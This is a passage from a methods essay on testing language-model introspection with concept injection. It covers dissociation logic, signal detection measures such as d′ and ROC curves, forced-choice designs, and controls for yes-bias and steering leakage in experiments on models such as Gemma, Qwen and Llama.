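Here x is the network's output at each step, and λ sets the amount of feedback. The network draws a spiral if λ is below 2 and a loop if it is above 2. Suppose it uses 1.95 for spirals and 2.05 for loops. Damage that cuts feedback by 5% lowers the loop setting to about 1.95, so the network can still draw spirals but not loops. Damage that increases feedback by 5% raises the spiral setting to about 2.05, so the network can no longer draw spirals. Ganis and Chater spread the work over many units so that no single unit was especially important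 to either task. They admit that one such network doesn't show that realistic networks commonly behave this way.

Something similar could happen with concept injection. The more strongly the injected concept pushes on the output, the more likely the model is to write the concept word. But when the push was too strong in Lindsey's experiment, the model wrote about vegetables instead of reporting an injected thought. A lesion that strengthened this push could therefore help identification and harm detection, and one that weakened it could do the opposite.

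Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed looking for a reversed association, a more demanding pattern in which performance on two tasks changes in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair. Researchers usually look for it with a state-trace plot, which Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014), in *State-trace analysis*, describe as a plot of performance on one measure against performance on another across several conditions. Three points are enough to show the pattern, and in this invented example the third comes from an undamaged model with a weaker injection.

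| Condition | Identification (horizontal axis) | Detection (vertical axis) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker injection, no lesion | 20% | 30% |
| Lesion 1 | 30% | 70% |
| Lesion 2 | 60% | 40% |

One process could explain the scores from the two lesions alone. As it increases, identification rises from 30% to 60% and detection falls from 70% to 40%. The weaker injection rules this out if each score always moves in one direction as the process increases. Ordering the conditions by identification would then also order them by the process, so detection should either rise throughout or fall throughout. Instead, it rises from 30% to 70% and then falls to 40%.

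The undamaged model at the normal injection strength may not work as the third condition. Suppose it scores 80% on detection and 70% on identification. Lesion 1 lowers only identification, to 30%, and lesion 2 lowers only detection, to 40%. This is a clean double dissociation, but a single process can explain it. As that process gets stronger, detection rises from 40% to 80% and then levels off, while identification stays at 70% and then falls to 30%. Ganis and Chater's network works in much this way. To rule out such an explanation, the researcher needs a condition that lowers both scores.

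A single process can easily produce a larger effect on one task than on the other, so this difference is much weaker evidence for separate processes than a reversed association is. Yet Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019) note in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology* that psychologists often base claims about separate processes on such differences.

A reversed association also has limits. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003) explain in *Beyond Existence* that it excludes a single process only if both tasks are monotonic, meaning that each score always moves in the same direction as the process increases. Injection strength doesn't meet this condition over its full range, because injections can be too weak or too strong. If detection peaked at a lower strength than identification, increasing the strength would first raise both scores, then raise identification while detection fell. Changing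 the strength alone would therefore produce a reversed association. The weaker injection in the example avoids this problem only if both scores are still rising with strength in the range used.

Even when both tasks are monotonic, a reversed association shows only that there is more than one process. Kadlec and van Rooij list six arrangements of two processes. The tasks may have one process each, share one of the two, or share both, and in each case the processes may be independent or linked. A reversed association is compatible with all six.

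Two processes can produce a reversed association even when one depends entirely on the other. Kadlec and van Rooij show this with a counterexample to Dunn and Kirsner's earlier view that the processes must be independent. In their example, the score on one task is the sum of two processes, p₁ + p₂, where p₂ = −p₁². The score is then p₁ − p₁², which rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and falls after that. Combining this task with one whose score rises steadily with p₁ gives a reversed association.

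A researcher can exclude every kind of link only by assuming that both scores and the link itself all move in the same direction. Under that assumption, a crossed pair of lesions is already enough to reject a single process. The third condition is useful to researchers who doubt the assumption, and anyone working with injected concepts has reason to doubt it.

A "process" here is anything that varies and affects the scores, and it has no particular location. The two processes behind a reversed association might be recognition of the injected concept and a general readiness to say "yes". A lesion that changes only that readiness gives no evidence about whether noticing and naming are separate.

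### Is the argument circular?

In *What do double dissociations prove?*, Van Orden, Pennington and Stone (2001) object to any use of double dissociations as evidence for modules. They argue that researchers must assume modules to decide which patients are pure cases, and then cite those cases as evidence for modules. If a patient has other deficits, a defender of modules can dismiss the case as impure or propose another module.

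*Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks* describes a traditional view in which researchers first assume that the mind consists of discrete components, then use dissociations to work out what those components are. But Goldberg (1995), in *Rise and Fall of Modular Orthodoxy*, points out that the case for modules in the cortex itself rests on strong dissociations after local damage.

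An ablation study could go wrong in the same way. A researcher who already believed in a separate detector might dismiss as too broad every lesion that harmed both capacities, and keep the few that harmed only one. Researchers can largely avoid this by deciding beforehand which lesions to exclude and reporting all the others.

Davies answers the critics by returning to inference to the best explanation. Networks such as Plaut's give researchers more possible explanations to compare, but don't require them to abandon the evidence.

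He suggests one such comparison, in which a researcher builds a network with two routes, trains one only on regular verbs and the other only on irregular verbs, and damages the network at random. If double dissociations were more common than the 1.3 in a million found with one route, finding a double dissociation would be evidence for two routes over one.

Chater is more sceptical of double dissociation as a general principle, but he also wants each case judged on its merits. He thinks even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if a whole class of models can't reproduce it. Davies's answer is convincing, but it leaves the researcher with more work, because rival explanations can only be compared if they are specific enough to predict the results of another lesion or condition.

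### What an ablation study has to exclude

Suppose one lesion in a language model impairs detection and another impairs identification. Before concluding that the two capacities have separate mechanisms, the researcher has to rule out the following explanations.

| Rival explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Both tasks use one resource, and one lesion is more severe. | Each lesion leaves its spared task reliably better than the other lesion does. |
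| The tasks depend on one process in opposite directions. | Another condition lowers both scores together, within a range where both tasks are monotonic. |
| The lesions were lucky. | New lesions at the same sites have the same effects on new concepts. |
| The scores are noisy. | Repeated measurements agree, and the gap is unusual given how closely the scores move together after comparable lesions. |
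| Both tasks use both sites, in different proportions. | Each task survives even the complete removal of the site that the other task needs. |
| The lesions only stopped the model from producing certain words. | The deficits remain when the model can answer in a different form. |
| Leakage keeps naming going after recognition has failed. | Naming stays accurate when the researcher controls for leakage. |
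| The lesions affected particular concepts. | The same deficits appear across many concepts, with the same concepts used for both tasks. |

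## Measuring detection and identification so that they can be compared

A lesion experiment compares a model's scores before and after damage, so a score is useful only if it falls when the model loses the capacity being measured and not otherwise. The commonly used percentages don't meet this standard. A model may report fewer injections because it has less information about them, or because it needs more evidence before it answers yes. It may also name fewer concepts than it detects only because naming is harder. Psychologists who study the perception of faint lights and sounds have worked on both problems since the 1950s, and most of the methods below come from their work.

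### Four rates and what moves them

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* defines four rates that cover most of the scores in this research. As in Lindsey's experiment, a second model grades the answers.

| Measure | Definition | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of injection trials on which the model claims an injected thought | How readily the model says yes |
| False positive rate | Share of trials without an injection on which it makes the same claim | How readily the model says yes |
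| Joint rate | Share of injection trials on which it claims a thought and names the right concept | Anything that affects either answer |
| Forced identification rate | Share of injection trials on which it names the right concept after the experimenter has written "yes" for it | Steering leakage and favourite guesses |

A detection rate can mislead unless it is compared with the false-positive rate. At an injection strength of 2, Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections. Its base version detected about 40%, but it also reported an injection on 42.3% of trials without one, so its answers carried no information about whether there was an injection.

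Macar and colleagues used grading instructions that count gibberish as a "no". This is reasonable for their purpose, since a model that repeats one word isn't reporting anything. But in a lesion study, damage that garbles the model's writing would lower the detection rate even if the model still registered every injection. It would also lower the false positive rate, which would make the model look cautious. Researchers should therefore count incoherent answers separately.

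Forced identification removes the model's bias against answering yes from the score, but it also changes the task, because the model no longer has to judge whether a thought was injected. The score therefore includes injections that the model would have denied, so the forced identification rate can be higher than the detection rate without contradiction.

Forced identification also has no obvious chance level, because the model can answer with any word. A model that always guesses "apple" is right once in 500 trials on average if apple is one of 500 concepts on the list, and once in ten if it is one of ten. The researcher can measure the chance level by writing "yes" into the model's answer on trials with no injection and counting how often its guess matches a concept drawn at random from the list.

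### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separately measures how well an observer can tell a signal from noise and how much evidence the observer requires before saying yes. In the theory's simplest form, each trial gives the observer one number, the strength of the evidence that a signal is present. Across trials, this number varies with a standard deviation of 1 around an average that is zero without a signal and higher with one. The observer says yes whenever the number exceeds a threshold.

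The distance between the two averages is the sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"). The position of the threshold is the criterion, c. A researcher can calculate both from the hit rate H, which here is the detection rate, and the false positive rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2.5%) is about −2. A d′ of 0 means the observer can't tell signal from noise. A c of 0 means the threshold is halfway between the two averages, and a positive c means the observer is cautious and says no when the evidence is evenly balanced. Base Gemma has a d′ of almost exactly 0, even though it reports 40% of injections.

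A higher detection rate can reflect greater sensitivity or a looser criterion for reporting an anomaly. Macar and colleagues removed from Gemma a direction in activation space associated with refusing requests. At a strength of 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. They conclude that refusal mechanisms inhibit true detection, which may be right, but these rates don't establish it.

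A false alarm rate of 0% makes d′ infinite, because z(0) is minus infinity, and infinity can't be the model's true sensitivity. A common remedy is to replace zero false alarms with half a false alarm, so that F becomes 0.5 divided by the number of control trials. The resulting d′ depends on how many control trials there were.

| Control trials assumed | d′ before | d′ after | c before | c after |
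|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.34 | 1.81 | 1.91 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 1.85 | 1.81 | 2.16 | 0.55 |
| 5,000 | 2.48 | 1.81 | 2.48 | 0.55 |

Sensitivity appears to rise with 100 control trials, stays about level with 500, and falls with 5,000. It would be unchanged if the actual false positive rate before the change was about one in 860, and 100 trials without a false alarm are too few to establish whether the rate was above or below that. The criterion drops sharply in every row, so the safe conclusion is that the model became much readier to answer yes.

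A change in readiness could account for nearly all of the rise in detection. In the row for 500 trials, a shift in the threshold alone that brought false positives to 7.3% would have raised detection from 10.8% to about 65%, slightly more than the observed 63.8%.

Macar and colleagues compare training methods by subtracting the false positive rate from the detection rate, which avoids the problem with zero. By this measure, the model improved from 10.8 to 56.5 points. But the psychologist John Swets argued that there is no model-free way to score such data, because every index of accuracy implies some account of how the observer decides. Subtraction implies that lowering the threshold raises both rates by the same amount. If the observer's evidence follows a bell curve both with and without a signal, a very cautious observer who lowers the threshold gains many detections for each extra false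 positive, so the subtracted score rises even though the observer can tell signal from noise no better than before.

The formula for d′ also assumes that evidence varies equally with and without a signal. Swets found d′ unreliable because real data often depart from this assumption, and concept injection data probably do too. In the main experiments, at a strength of 4, Gemma detected 97% of injections of "trees" and none of "monuments". Pooling such different concepts makes the evidence vary more on injection trials, but not on control trials. If evidence varied one and a half times as much on injection trials as on control trials, the distance between the averages in the 5,000-trial row would rise from 1.86 before the change to 1.98 after it, and the apparent fall in sensitivity would disappear.

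More control trials help, but a better solution is to measure performance at several thresholds. Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Two conditions that lie on the same curve differ only in criterion. With people, researchers obtain the curve by asking for confidence ratings or by encouraging caution. Macar and colleagues encouraged caution with a prompt that told the model that only 20% of trials contained an injection and that it should be conservative. With a language model, researchers can also take a more direct measurement by recording the logits for "yes" and "no" on every trial and using the difference between them as the evidence. They can apply any threshold afterwards and obtain a full curve even if the model never answers "yes".

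### Forced choice

A forced-choice test avoids most of the trouble with criteria by never asking whether there is a signal. For detection, the experimenter runs two passages, injects a concept during one of them and asks which. A model that always says yes gains nothing, and a model with no information scores 50%. If the evidence is a single number that varies equally in both passages, then

d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct)

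so 76% correct corresponds to a d′ of 1. The model may still prefer to answer "the first", which the experimenter handles by injecting into each passage equally often. Macar and colleagues describe a test by Victor Godet that likewise required no "yes" or "no", and in which a model still detected injections more often than chance.

Identification can also be tested by forced choice. After injecting "bread", the experimenter asks the model to choose from a list of options, such as "bread" and "violin". Chance accuracy is 50% with two options, 10% with ten and 0.2% with 500.

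One reason not to subtract a naming percentage from a detection percentage is that the two tests have different chance levels. A yes/no test has no fixed chance level, because a model that always says yes detects 100% of injections. Open naming has a chance level close to zero, which depends on how large a vocabulary the model chooses from. If a model detects 60% of injections and names 20%, the 40-point difference has no consistent unit, and it would change if the researcher reworded either question.

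Giving the detection and identification tasks two options each gives them the same chance level but doesn't make them equally hard. To compare results on the two tasks, a researcher needs to work out how well a model would do on each if it used the same single source of evidence for both.

### What one source of evidence predicts

Suppose that a model has 500 channels, one for each concept. Each channel's value varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1. Its average is 4 when its concept is injected and 0 otherwise. The model answers yes if the highest channel value exceeds a threshold, and when it names a concept, it names the one whose channel has the highest value. This imaginary model has no separate mechanisms for detection and naming.

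Let M be the number of channels, s the strength of the signal and k the threshold. If the channels vary independently, then

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(k)ᴹ

detection rate = 1 − Φ(k − s) Φ(k)ᴹ⁻¹

forced identification rate = ∫ φ(x − s) Φ(x)ᴹ⁻¹ dx

Here Φ(k) is the share of the bell curve that lies below k, and φ is the height of the curve. The first formula is one minus the probability that all 500 channels stay below the threshold. The last formula is the probability that the injected channel has a higher value than the other 499.

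A threshold of about 4.11 gives false positives on 1% of control trials. The table shows the results for a signal strength of 4, a weaker signal and a stronger one.

| Signal strength | Injections detected | Named correctly, if detected | Named correctly, if forced | Named correctly when forced, if first denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 94% | 49% | 41% |
| 4 | 46% | 99% | 82% | 67% |
| 5 | 82% | nearly 100% | 97% | 83% |

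At a strength of 4, forced naming is 36 points higher than detection, although both use the same evidence. This is because detection has to clear a threshold that must be high when there are 500 noisy channels, while naming only requires the right channel to exceed the others.

The last column shows that when this model denies an injection and the experimenter forces it to name one anyway, it is right two times in three. Accurate naming after a "no" is therefore not evidence that naming bypasses detection, so it isn't enough to establish a counterpart to K.F., the patient who could learn lists that he couldn't repeat.

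A change of threshold can also be mistaken for a loss of the ability to detect. With the signal still at 4, raising the threshold until false positives fall from 10% to 0.1% cuts detection from 71% to 27% but leaves forced naming at 82%. A researcher who saw this pattern after ablating a component might conclude that detection had failed and identification had survived, when the ablation had only raised the model's threshold for saying yes.

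The same evidence also gives very different scores when the questions change. This model is right about 88% of the time when it has to say which of two passages contained an injection, and 99.8% of the time when it has to choose between the injected concept and one other. Identification looks easier than detection in these two-choice tests because the model only has to compare the two named channels, whereas in the detection task noise in any channel can mislead it. Using the ordinary formula for d′ doesn't solve the problem, since it turns 46% hits and 1% false positives into a d′ of 2.2 although the signal strength is 4. The sound procedure is to estimate the signal strength from each task under the same model and check whether one value fits both.

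The detection/recognition theorem, a 1975 result in signal detection theory, uses how well an observer detects that a signal is present to predict how well the observer will identify which of several possible signals it is. It assumes that the signals are equally strong and don't overlap. In a textbook chapter on identification, Hautus, Macmillan and Creelman recommend using an identification operating characteristic to analyse experiments that combine the two tasks. This curve is like the ROC, but it replaces the detection rate with the rate of both detecting a signal and naming it correctly. In the 500-channel model the two curves almost coincide at low false positive rates, because nearly every detected concept is also named.

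If an injection affects only its own channel, the share of injection trials on which this model detects the injection but gives the wrong name can't be higher than the false positive rate. The model gives a wrong name only when another channel exceeds the threshold, and that happens no more often than on control trials. This prediction doesn't depend on the bell curve, on equal signal strengths or on independent channels.

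Gemma exceeds this limit. At a strength of 2, it claimed an injected thought on 10.8% of injection trials and met the joint criterion on 4.6%, so 6.2% had a claim but no accepted name, compared with a false positive rate of 0%. After Macar and colleagues removed the refusal-related direction, the joint rate was 24.1%, and another 39.7% of trials had a claim but no accepted name, compared with 7.3% false positives. The joint criterion also rejects answers that mention the concept too early, but that rule would have to account for most of these failures for the results to fit the limit. Qwen3-VL-8B, which claimed an injection on most trials but rarely gave the exact word, exceeds the limit by even more.

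Gemma also does worse at forced naming than a one-source model would. In one set of 100 concepts injected at strength 4, undamaged Gemma detected 39.5% of injections and named 57.7% when forced. A one-source model with 500 channels and the same detection rate would name 77% if its false positive rate were 1%, and 89% if it were 0.1%. Gemma isn't told that the list has only 500 concepts, so it may be choosing from many more. Even with 50,000 channels and a 1% false positive rate, the one-source model would name about 70%.

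These results reject the simplest model with one source of evidence. They don't yet require two mechanisms, because the limit on wrong names holds only if an injection doesn't affect the other channels, and it probably does. A vector for "bread" may well also excite the channels for "toast" and "flour". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that a single direction accounted for 18.4% of the variation among its 500 concept vectors, so the vectors have a good deal in common. If an injection raises many channels at once, the strongest one will often exceed the threshold and have the wrong name, even though there is still only one source of evidence.

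A model could also have an accurate internal signal but lose part of it when putting it into words. Before inferring two mechanisms, a researcher must therefore find that the data violate the benchmark and show that neither overlap nor this loss can explain the violation. Any benchmark for a lesioned model should be fitted to that model's own false positive rate, since the lesion may have moved the threshold.

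### Knowing that an object is there and knowing what it is

Vision researchers have had a similar dispute. In *Visual Recognition*, Grill-Spector and Kanwisher (2003) tested whether people detect that a picture contains an object before they recognise the object. They showed photographs for 17 to 167 milliseconds, each followed immediately by a masking pattern that cut short the processing of the image. In the detection task, people said whether the picture contained an object or was a scrambled texture. In the categorisation task, they said what kind of object it was, such as a car, a dog or a flower. In the identification task, they made finer distinctions, such as between pigeons and other birds.

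Performance on identification was worse than on the other tasks at exposures of 33, 50 and 68 milliseconds. Performance on detection and categorisation was nearly identical at every exposure, even though detection had two possible answers and categorisation had ten. The paper's conclusion is its subtitle, "as soon as you know it is there, you know what it is".

To compare tasks with different numbers of answers, Grill-Spector and Kanwisher corrected for guessing with the formula

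corrected accuracy = (hits − false alarms) ÷ (1 − false alarms)

This assumes that people either see the object or guess. If people have graded evidence, equal corrected scores on a two-choice task and a ten-choice task don't imply equal information. The second experiment is better evidence, because each task had two answers and half the trials contained a target. Detection and categorisation again matched, this time in reaction time as well as accuracy. When the third experiment left out the mask, accuracy was too close to perfect to be informative. Reaction times for detection and categorisation still matched, but identification took about 100 milliseconds longer.

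Two separate processes could still happen to take the same time on average. In the fourth experiment, people therefore gave two answers on each trial. Each trial had two brief intervals in a row, one with an object and one with random dots, and people said which interval had the object and whether it was a car or a face. When they got either answer wrong, they were at chance on the other.

A strongest-channel model predicts this. Suppose each interval has one channel for cars and one for faces, and a car appears in the first interval. If the strongest of the four channels belongs to the second interval, it contains only noise, so it is as likely to be the car channel as the face channel. If the strongest is a face channel, it is equally likely to come from either interval. Forced choice makes the test much more informative than a yes/no question would, because caution can't cause a wrong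 answer.

The pattern changed when every object was a man's face and people had to say whether it was the actor Harrison Ford. People identified the face better when they had detected it, but correct identification did not go with better detection. Grill-Spector and Kanwisher take this as evidence that detection comes before identification. However, overlap between channels would give much the same result, because all male faces excite nearly the same channels. A channel for the wrong man can therefore respond most strongly and still indicate the right interval.

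Others soon found conditions in which people detected objects more easily than they categorised them. According to *The timing of visual object categorization* (2011), a review of the field, Michael Mack, Isabel Gauthier, Javid Sadr and Thomas Palmeri found in 2008 that turning pictures upside down or degrading them impaired categorisation but not detection. Temporal Dynamics Learning Center's *Knowing An Object Is There Does Not Necessarily Mean You Know What* says their work overturns the view that people recognise an object as soon as they detect it. Bowers and Jones came to a similar conclusion in "Detecting objects is easier than categorizing them". *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations* introduces the controversy by setting the opposing titles side by side.

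Both sides' results can be right, because the two sides used different pictures and tasks. *Object Localization Does Not Imply Awareness of Object Category* summarises the evidence as showing that detection and categorisation coincide for whole, intact objects, but categorisation is worse for degraded ones. An upright photograph of a car may provide so much evidence that viewers who detect the car can also categorise it.

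The result with upside-down pictures is only a single dissociation. It rules out the strong claim that detection and identification are always the same act, but it doesn't show that they use different evidence. An upside-down dog has much the same texture and contrast as an upright one, and people may need only those to tell it from a scrambled picture. Grill-Spector and Kanwisher had themselves warned that people could detect objects from such low-level information. Concept injection raises the same concern when the control trials have no injection at all, because a model might pass by noticing any disturbance to its activity. What "detection" means in a test therefore depends partly on the choice of "nothing there" trials.

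The alternatives in the categorisation task matter just as much. Telling a dog from a car is easier than telling a dog from a cat, even though the answer is "dog" both times. Even in Grill-Spector and Kanwisher's second experiment, people were slower at the shortest exposures, and less accurate at 50 milliseconds, when they had to tell dogs from birds and fish than when they only had to detect them. *Decoupling Object Detection and Categorization* (2010) varied the categories that people had to tell apart, and found that this changed whether success at detection depended on success at categorisation. The original experiment used cars and faces, which are very different from each other.

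A model's identification score depends on the options it is offered, because "bread or toast" requires a finer distinction than "bread or violin". It also depends on how specific the answer must be. People can often tell that a picture shows an animal before they can tell that it shows a bird, and a model might similarly recognise an injection of "bread" only as something to do with food. If the grader accepts "food" as well as "bread", the identification score will be higher and the gap between detection and identification will shrink, even though the model hasn't changed.

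Better performance on one task also does not show that the task happens first. *The timing of visual object categorization* compares two accounts of why some judgements are quicker. In one, the brain categorises an object in stages, and later stages begin only after earlier ones finish. In the other, evidence for all the judgements builds up at the same time, and the easy judgements reach their thresholds sooner. The review favours the second account, partly because when people had to respond at set moments, their accuracy at broad and fine categories rose above chance at the same time and differed only in how quickly it improved.

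*Shared attention in detection and identification* (Hafter and Bonnel, 1995), a study that combined sight and hearing, matched the two tasks more closely by using the same signals for both. Each signal was a brief increase or decrease in a continuous light or tone. In the detection task, people said yes to a change in either direction and no if nothing changed. In the identification task, a change occurred on every trial, and people said which direction it went. Both tasks had two possible answers, and people monitored either one source or two at once.

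In *detection and identification*, a message to a mailing list for hearing researchers, Mapes-Riordan (1998) reports a later result by Hafter, Bonnel and Gallun that dividing attention harmed identification but not detection. Difficulty alone is a poor explanation, because identification should have been the easier task if the only evidence were one number for how far the light or tone had moved. Up and down would then be further from each other than either is from no change. This is still a single dissociation, but it is stronger than one between a yes/no question and an open request for a name, because the researchers had worked out which task would be harder if both relied on a single source of evidence.

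## Controls needed before any lesion is made

A model that recognises nothing can still produce a double dissociation between detection and identification. Suppose an injection makes the model more likely to answer yes to any question and more likely to use the injected word in its answer. The model will then claim to detect injected thoughts and will often name them correctly. A lesion that blocks the bias towards yes will lower the detection score without affecting naming, while a lesion that blocks the bias towards the injected word will lower the naming score without affecting detection. Repeating the lesions on new concepts would produce the same pattern. Researchers therefore need to find out how much of each score comes from effects like these before they ablate anything.

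### A push towards yes

Control trials without an injection can't reveal a yes-bias that the injection causes. A model may give no false positives on those trials even if all its correct detections come from this bias. To test for it, the researcher has to inject the concept and ask about something else. Lindsey did this with unrelated questions and found no increase in yes answers, but counting answers can miss a bias.

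In *Introspection or confusion?*, Victor Godet measured the bias more directly, mainly in a Mistral model with 22 billion parameters. Godet injected the difference between a greeting in ordinary letters and the same greeting in capitals. The model then had to say either whether it detected an injected thought or whether it believed that 1 + 1 = 3. For each question Godet recorded

Δ = logit("Yes") − logit("No")

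The model favours "yes" when Δ is above zero. Δ rose similarly for both questions as the injection grew stronger, and the results for the two questions also matched when Godet varied the layer.

Counting answers would miss this. Suppose, for example, that Δ starts at −2 for the detection question and −8 for the arithmetic question, and an injection adds 3 to both. If yes and no are the only possible answers, the probability of yes is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−Δ). It rises from 12% to 73% on the detection question, but only from 0.03% to 0.7% on the arithmetic question. A researcher who counted answers would see a large effect on the first question and almost none on the second, even though the injection changed Δ by the same amount on both.

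Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, made the same comparison more systematically in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They injected a concept into the tokens of one short sentence and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in that sentence. Without an injection, Δ was −3.96. The strongest injection at the first layer raised Δ by 3.19 on this question and by 3.22 on factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999 and differed by 0.01 logits on average. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the general shift explains all of the apparent detection.

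The reported 97.3% accuracy at that setting overstates how much detection there was to explain, because it was reached only after subtracting the model's starting preference for no. Δ rose by 3.19, from −3.96 to −0.77, so on average the model still favoured no. For injections at layer 8 and later, both kinds of question moved slightly towards no on average.

The effect may be better described as a loss of confidence. In *Introspection or entropy?*, Agastya Sridharan tested 14 open models and found that injection tended to shrink the gap between yes and no. Questions that began with a confident no moved towards yes, while those that began with a confident yes, such as whether the Earth is round, often moved towards no. Some models did not follow this pattern, but a question's starting Δ predicted most of its shift.

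Data from much larger models fit this account. In *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, another version of their study of Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) put 20 unrelated questions to each model under injection. Qwen normally answered no to 18 of them, and under injection only one of these rose above 3% yes. That question, whether it had a special interest in fruits, reached 22.7%, which may be related to Qwen's habit of guessing "apple". Qwen normally answered yes to the other two questions, but under injection it did so only 54.0% and 51.5% of the time. A bias towards yes can't explain that fall, though garbled answers might explain part of it.

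If injection moves every answer towards uncertainty, the control question has to start at the same Δ as the detection question, or a difference between their shifts is hard to interpret. Sridharan subtracted the shift on factual questions from the shift on the detection question and got an average of 0.013 logits over the 14 models, which is indistinguishable from zero. But individual models ranged from +4.14 to −2.83, so the average does not show that every model lacks a detection signal. The large negative scores show that something other than introspection can make the shifts differ by several logits, so a large positive score doesn't establish introspection.

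A reader repeated Godet's test on two Gemma 2 models, using vectors made with Lindsey's method, and got mixed results. With "logic", the models' answers moved to yes on the detection question but stayed below their starting point on the control question. With "water", the answers to the two questions moved more nearly together. Researchers therefore have to run the control for each concept, because an average over many concepts could hide a real signal in some of them.

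A forced-choice test also avoids the problem. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which one. They moved the injection through all ten positions so that favoring a particular number would not raise the model's score. The model was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. In another test, they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, asked which injection was stronger, then swapped the strengths and asked again. Accuracy reached 83%, against 50% by chance, and was higher when the strengths were further apart.

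The model's yes/no answers carried no information about the injection, but the model still had information about its location and strength. However, the 88% came from injections at layer 2, and accuracy fell to chance for injections beyond layer 8. At layer 2 the model has barely begun to process the text, so adding a vector there is much like changing the words. The model may have found the odd sentence in a list rather than noticed something odd about its own processing. Location is still a better detection score for a lesion study than a yes/no answer.

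### Strange claims in the same format

Models that keep answering factual questions correctly under injection may still wrongly say yes to questions that resemble the detection question. Lederman and Mahowald kept the format of the injection prompt, including the statement that half the trials would be controls, but changed what the researcher was supposedly doing. In one version, the researcher could give the model the sensation of having hands. Under injection, Qwen said yes on 29% of trials. Another version asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen always said no without an injection, but with one it said yes on 12–16% of trials at the most susceptible layer. By comparison, it detected real injections on about 30–60% of trials.

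Lederman and Mahowald take the lower rates on impossible claims as a sign that detection is partly genuine. But a claim's plausibility also affects its starting Δ. A model that strongly favors answering no when asked whether it has hands needs a larger increase in Δ to say yes. Suppose an injection adds the same amount to every Δ and produces 50% yes answers about injected thoughts. It would then produce 29% on the hands question if that question started just 0.9 logits lower, and 16% on the cow question if that one started 1.7 logits lower. Differences that small would not be surprising between such different questions.

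Better evidence comes from inside the model. The logit lens applies the model's final conversion step to an earlier layer to show which words the model favours at that depth. When the models denied an injection that had taken place, the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on trials without an injection. On the unrelated factual questions, injection mostly left this ratio at or below its normal level. These results are hard to reconcile with a general push towards yes, at least in these two models. But the factual questions did not share the wording of the injection prompt, so injection might still push the models towards yes only when that wording is used. Taking the same measurement on the hands and cow questions would help to settle this.

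Lederman and Mahowald's most revealing control question was about another model. They gave Qwen a transcript in which a researcher explained the injection experiment to a second, fictional model, which replied only "Ok". They then asked Qwen whether the researcher had injected a thought into that second model. The transcript contained no evidence either way, and without an injection Qwen never answered yes. When they injected a concept into Qwen itself, it often answered yes. At some layers and strengths, it did so more often than it reported an injection into itself.

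One explanation is that the injection changes what text Qwen expects. With "bread" injected into its activity, an ordinary transcript that never mentions bread is unexpected, and Qwen infers that someone has tampered with something. Another is that this kind of prompt simply makes an injected model answer yes.

Neither explanation seemed to account for the results at early layers, where Qwen reported injections into itself much more often than injections into the other model. The gap reached 51 percentage points at layer 25. Lederman and Mahowald first took it as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its internal state. They later doubted this because the prompt asking about the other model was much longer. When they asked about Qwen's own state in an equally long prompt, with a transcript of a conversation between the researcher and "yourself", its early-layer detection rates fell to about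 the same low level as for the other model, suggesting that prompt length had produced the gap.

They then wrote a short prompt about a second model called "Chat". With it, Qwen claimed injections in Chat far more often than it had with the long transcript, though in many cases still less often than it claimed injections in itself. The remaining gap supports direct access, but they are wary of it because the prompt used an unfamiliar conversational role and the results had already been so sensitive to wording.

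If the detection prompt is short and the identification prompt is long, a lesion that weakens the model's use of distant text could lower one score but not the other. The two tasks should therefore share as much of their prompt as possible, and the false claims used as controls should match that prompt in length as well as wording.

### Naming without recognition

Steering leakage is one case of causal bypassing, a general problem described in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025). Causal bypassing occurs when an intervention changes an internal state and also produces a correct report of that state by a route that does not depend on the state itself.

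Morris and Plunkett propose finding an intervention that could not plausibly produce an accurate report except through the state itself. They first thought the yes/no part of Lindsey's test came close to this, but later added a note that even this part might not avoid the problem. For example, it could fail if the intervention causes a general loss of confidence, which makes "yes" more likely on exactly the trials where "yes" is correct.

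The practical control for naming is to stop injecting before the answer begins, so that nothing is added at the token where the model chooses the concept word. The injected signal can still reach that token through attention, but only after some of the model's own processing. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, detection hardly changed, but mentions of the concept fell sharply for injections at middle and late layers.

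Stopping the injection early doesn't remove every shortcut. Attention could still carry "bread" forward much as it would if the word had appeared in the prompt, and a model that has just read "bread" is more likely to write it. To measure this effect, the researcher can make the same injection, ask the model to name any word, and count how often it names the injected one. Forced identification is evidence that the model has identified the injected thought only to the extent that its accuracy exceeds this baseline.

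Injecting only into the prompt may weaken the injection too much. Singh and colleagues found that doing so had no effect on how Gemma 3 27B answered neutral requests such as "tell me something", so for that model they went back to injecting throughout the answer. They had injected only into the last line of the prompt, so injecting into a longer stretch might work. Much of the ablation research uses Gemma 3 27B, so that model's naming scores need particular care.

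Sridharan devised a different control for leakage, in which the model confirms or denies a named concept. The researcher tells the model that it may have been injected with a thought about oceans, and asks whether it detects one. On some trials the injected vector stands for "oceans", and on others for something very different, such as "masquerades". Leakage makes the word "oceans" more likely, but the model answers only yes or no, so leakage can't produce a difference between the two kinds of trial. A bias towards yes can't either, as long as both vectors cause it equally. A model that can identify the concept should be more likely to say yes when the injected concept matches the named one.

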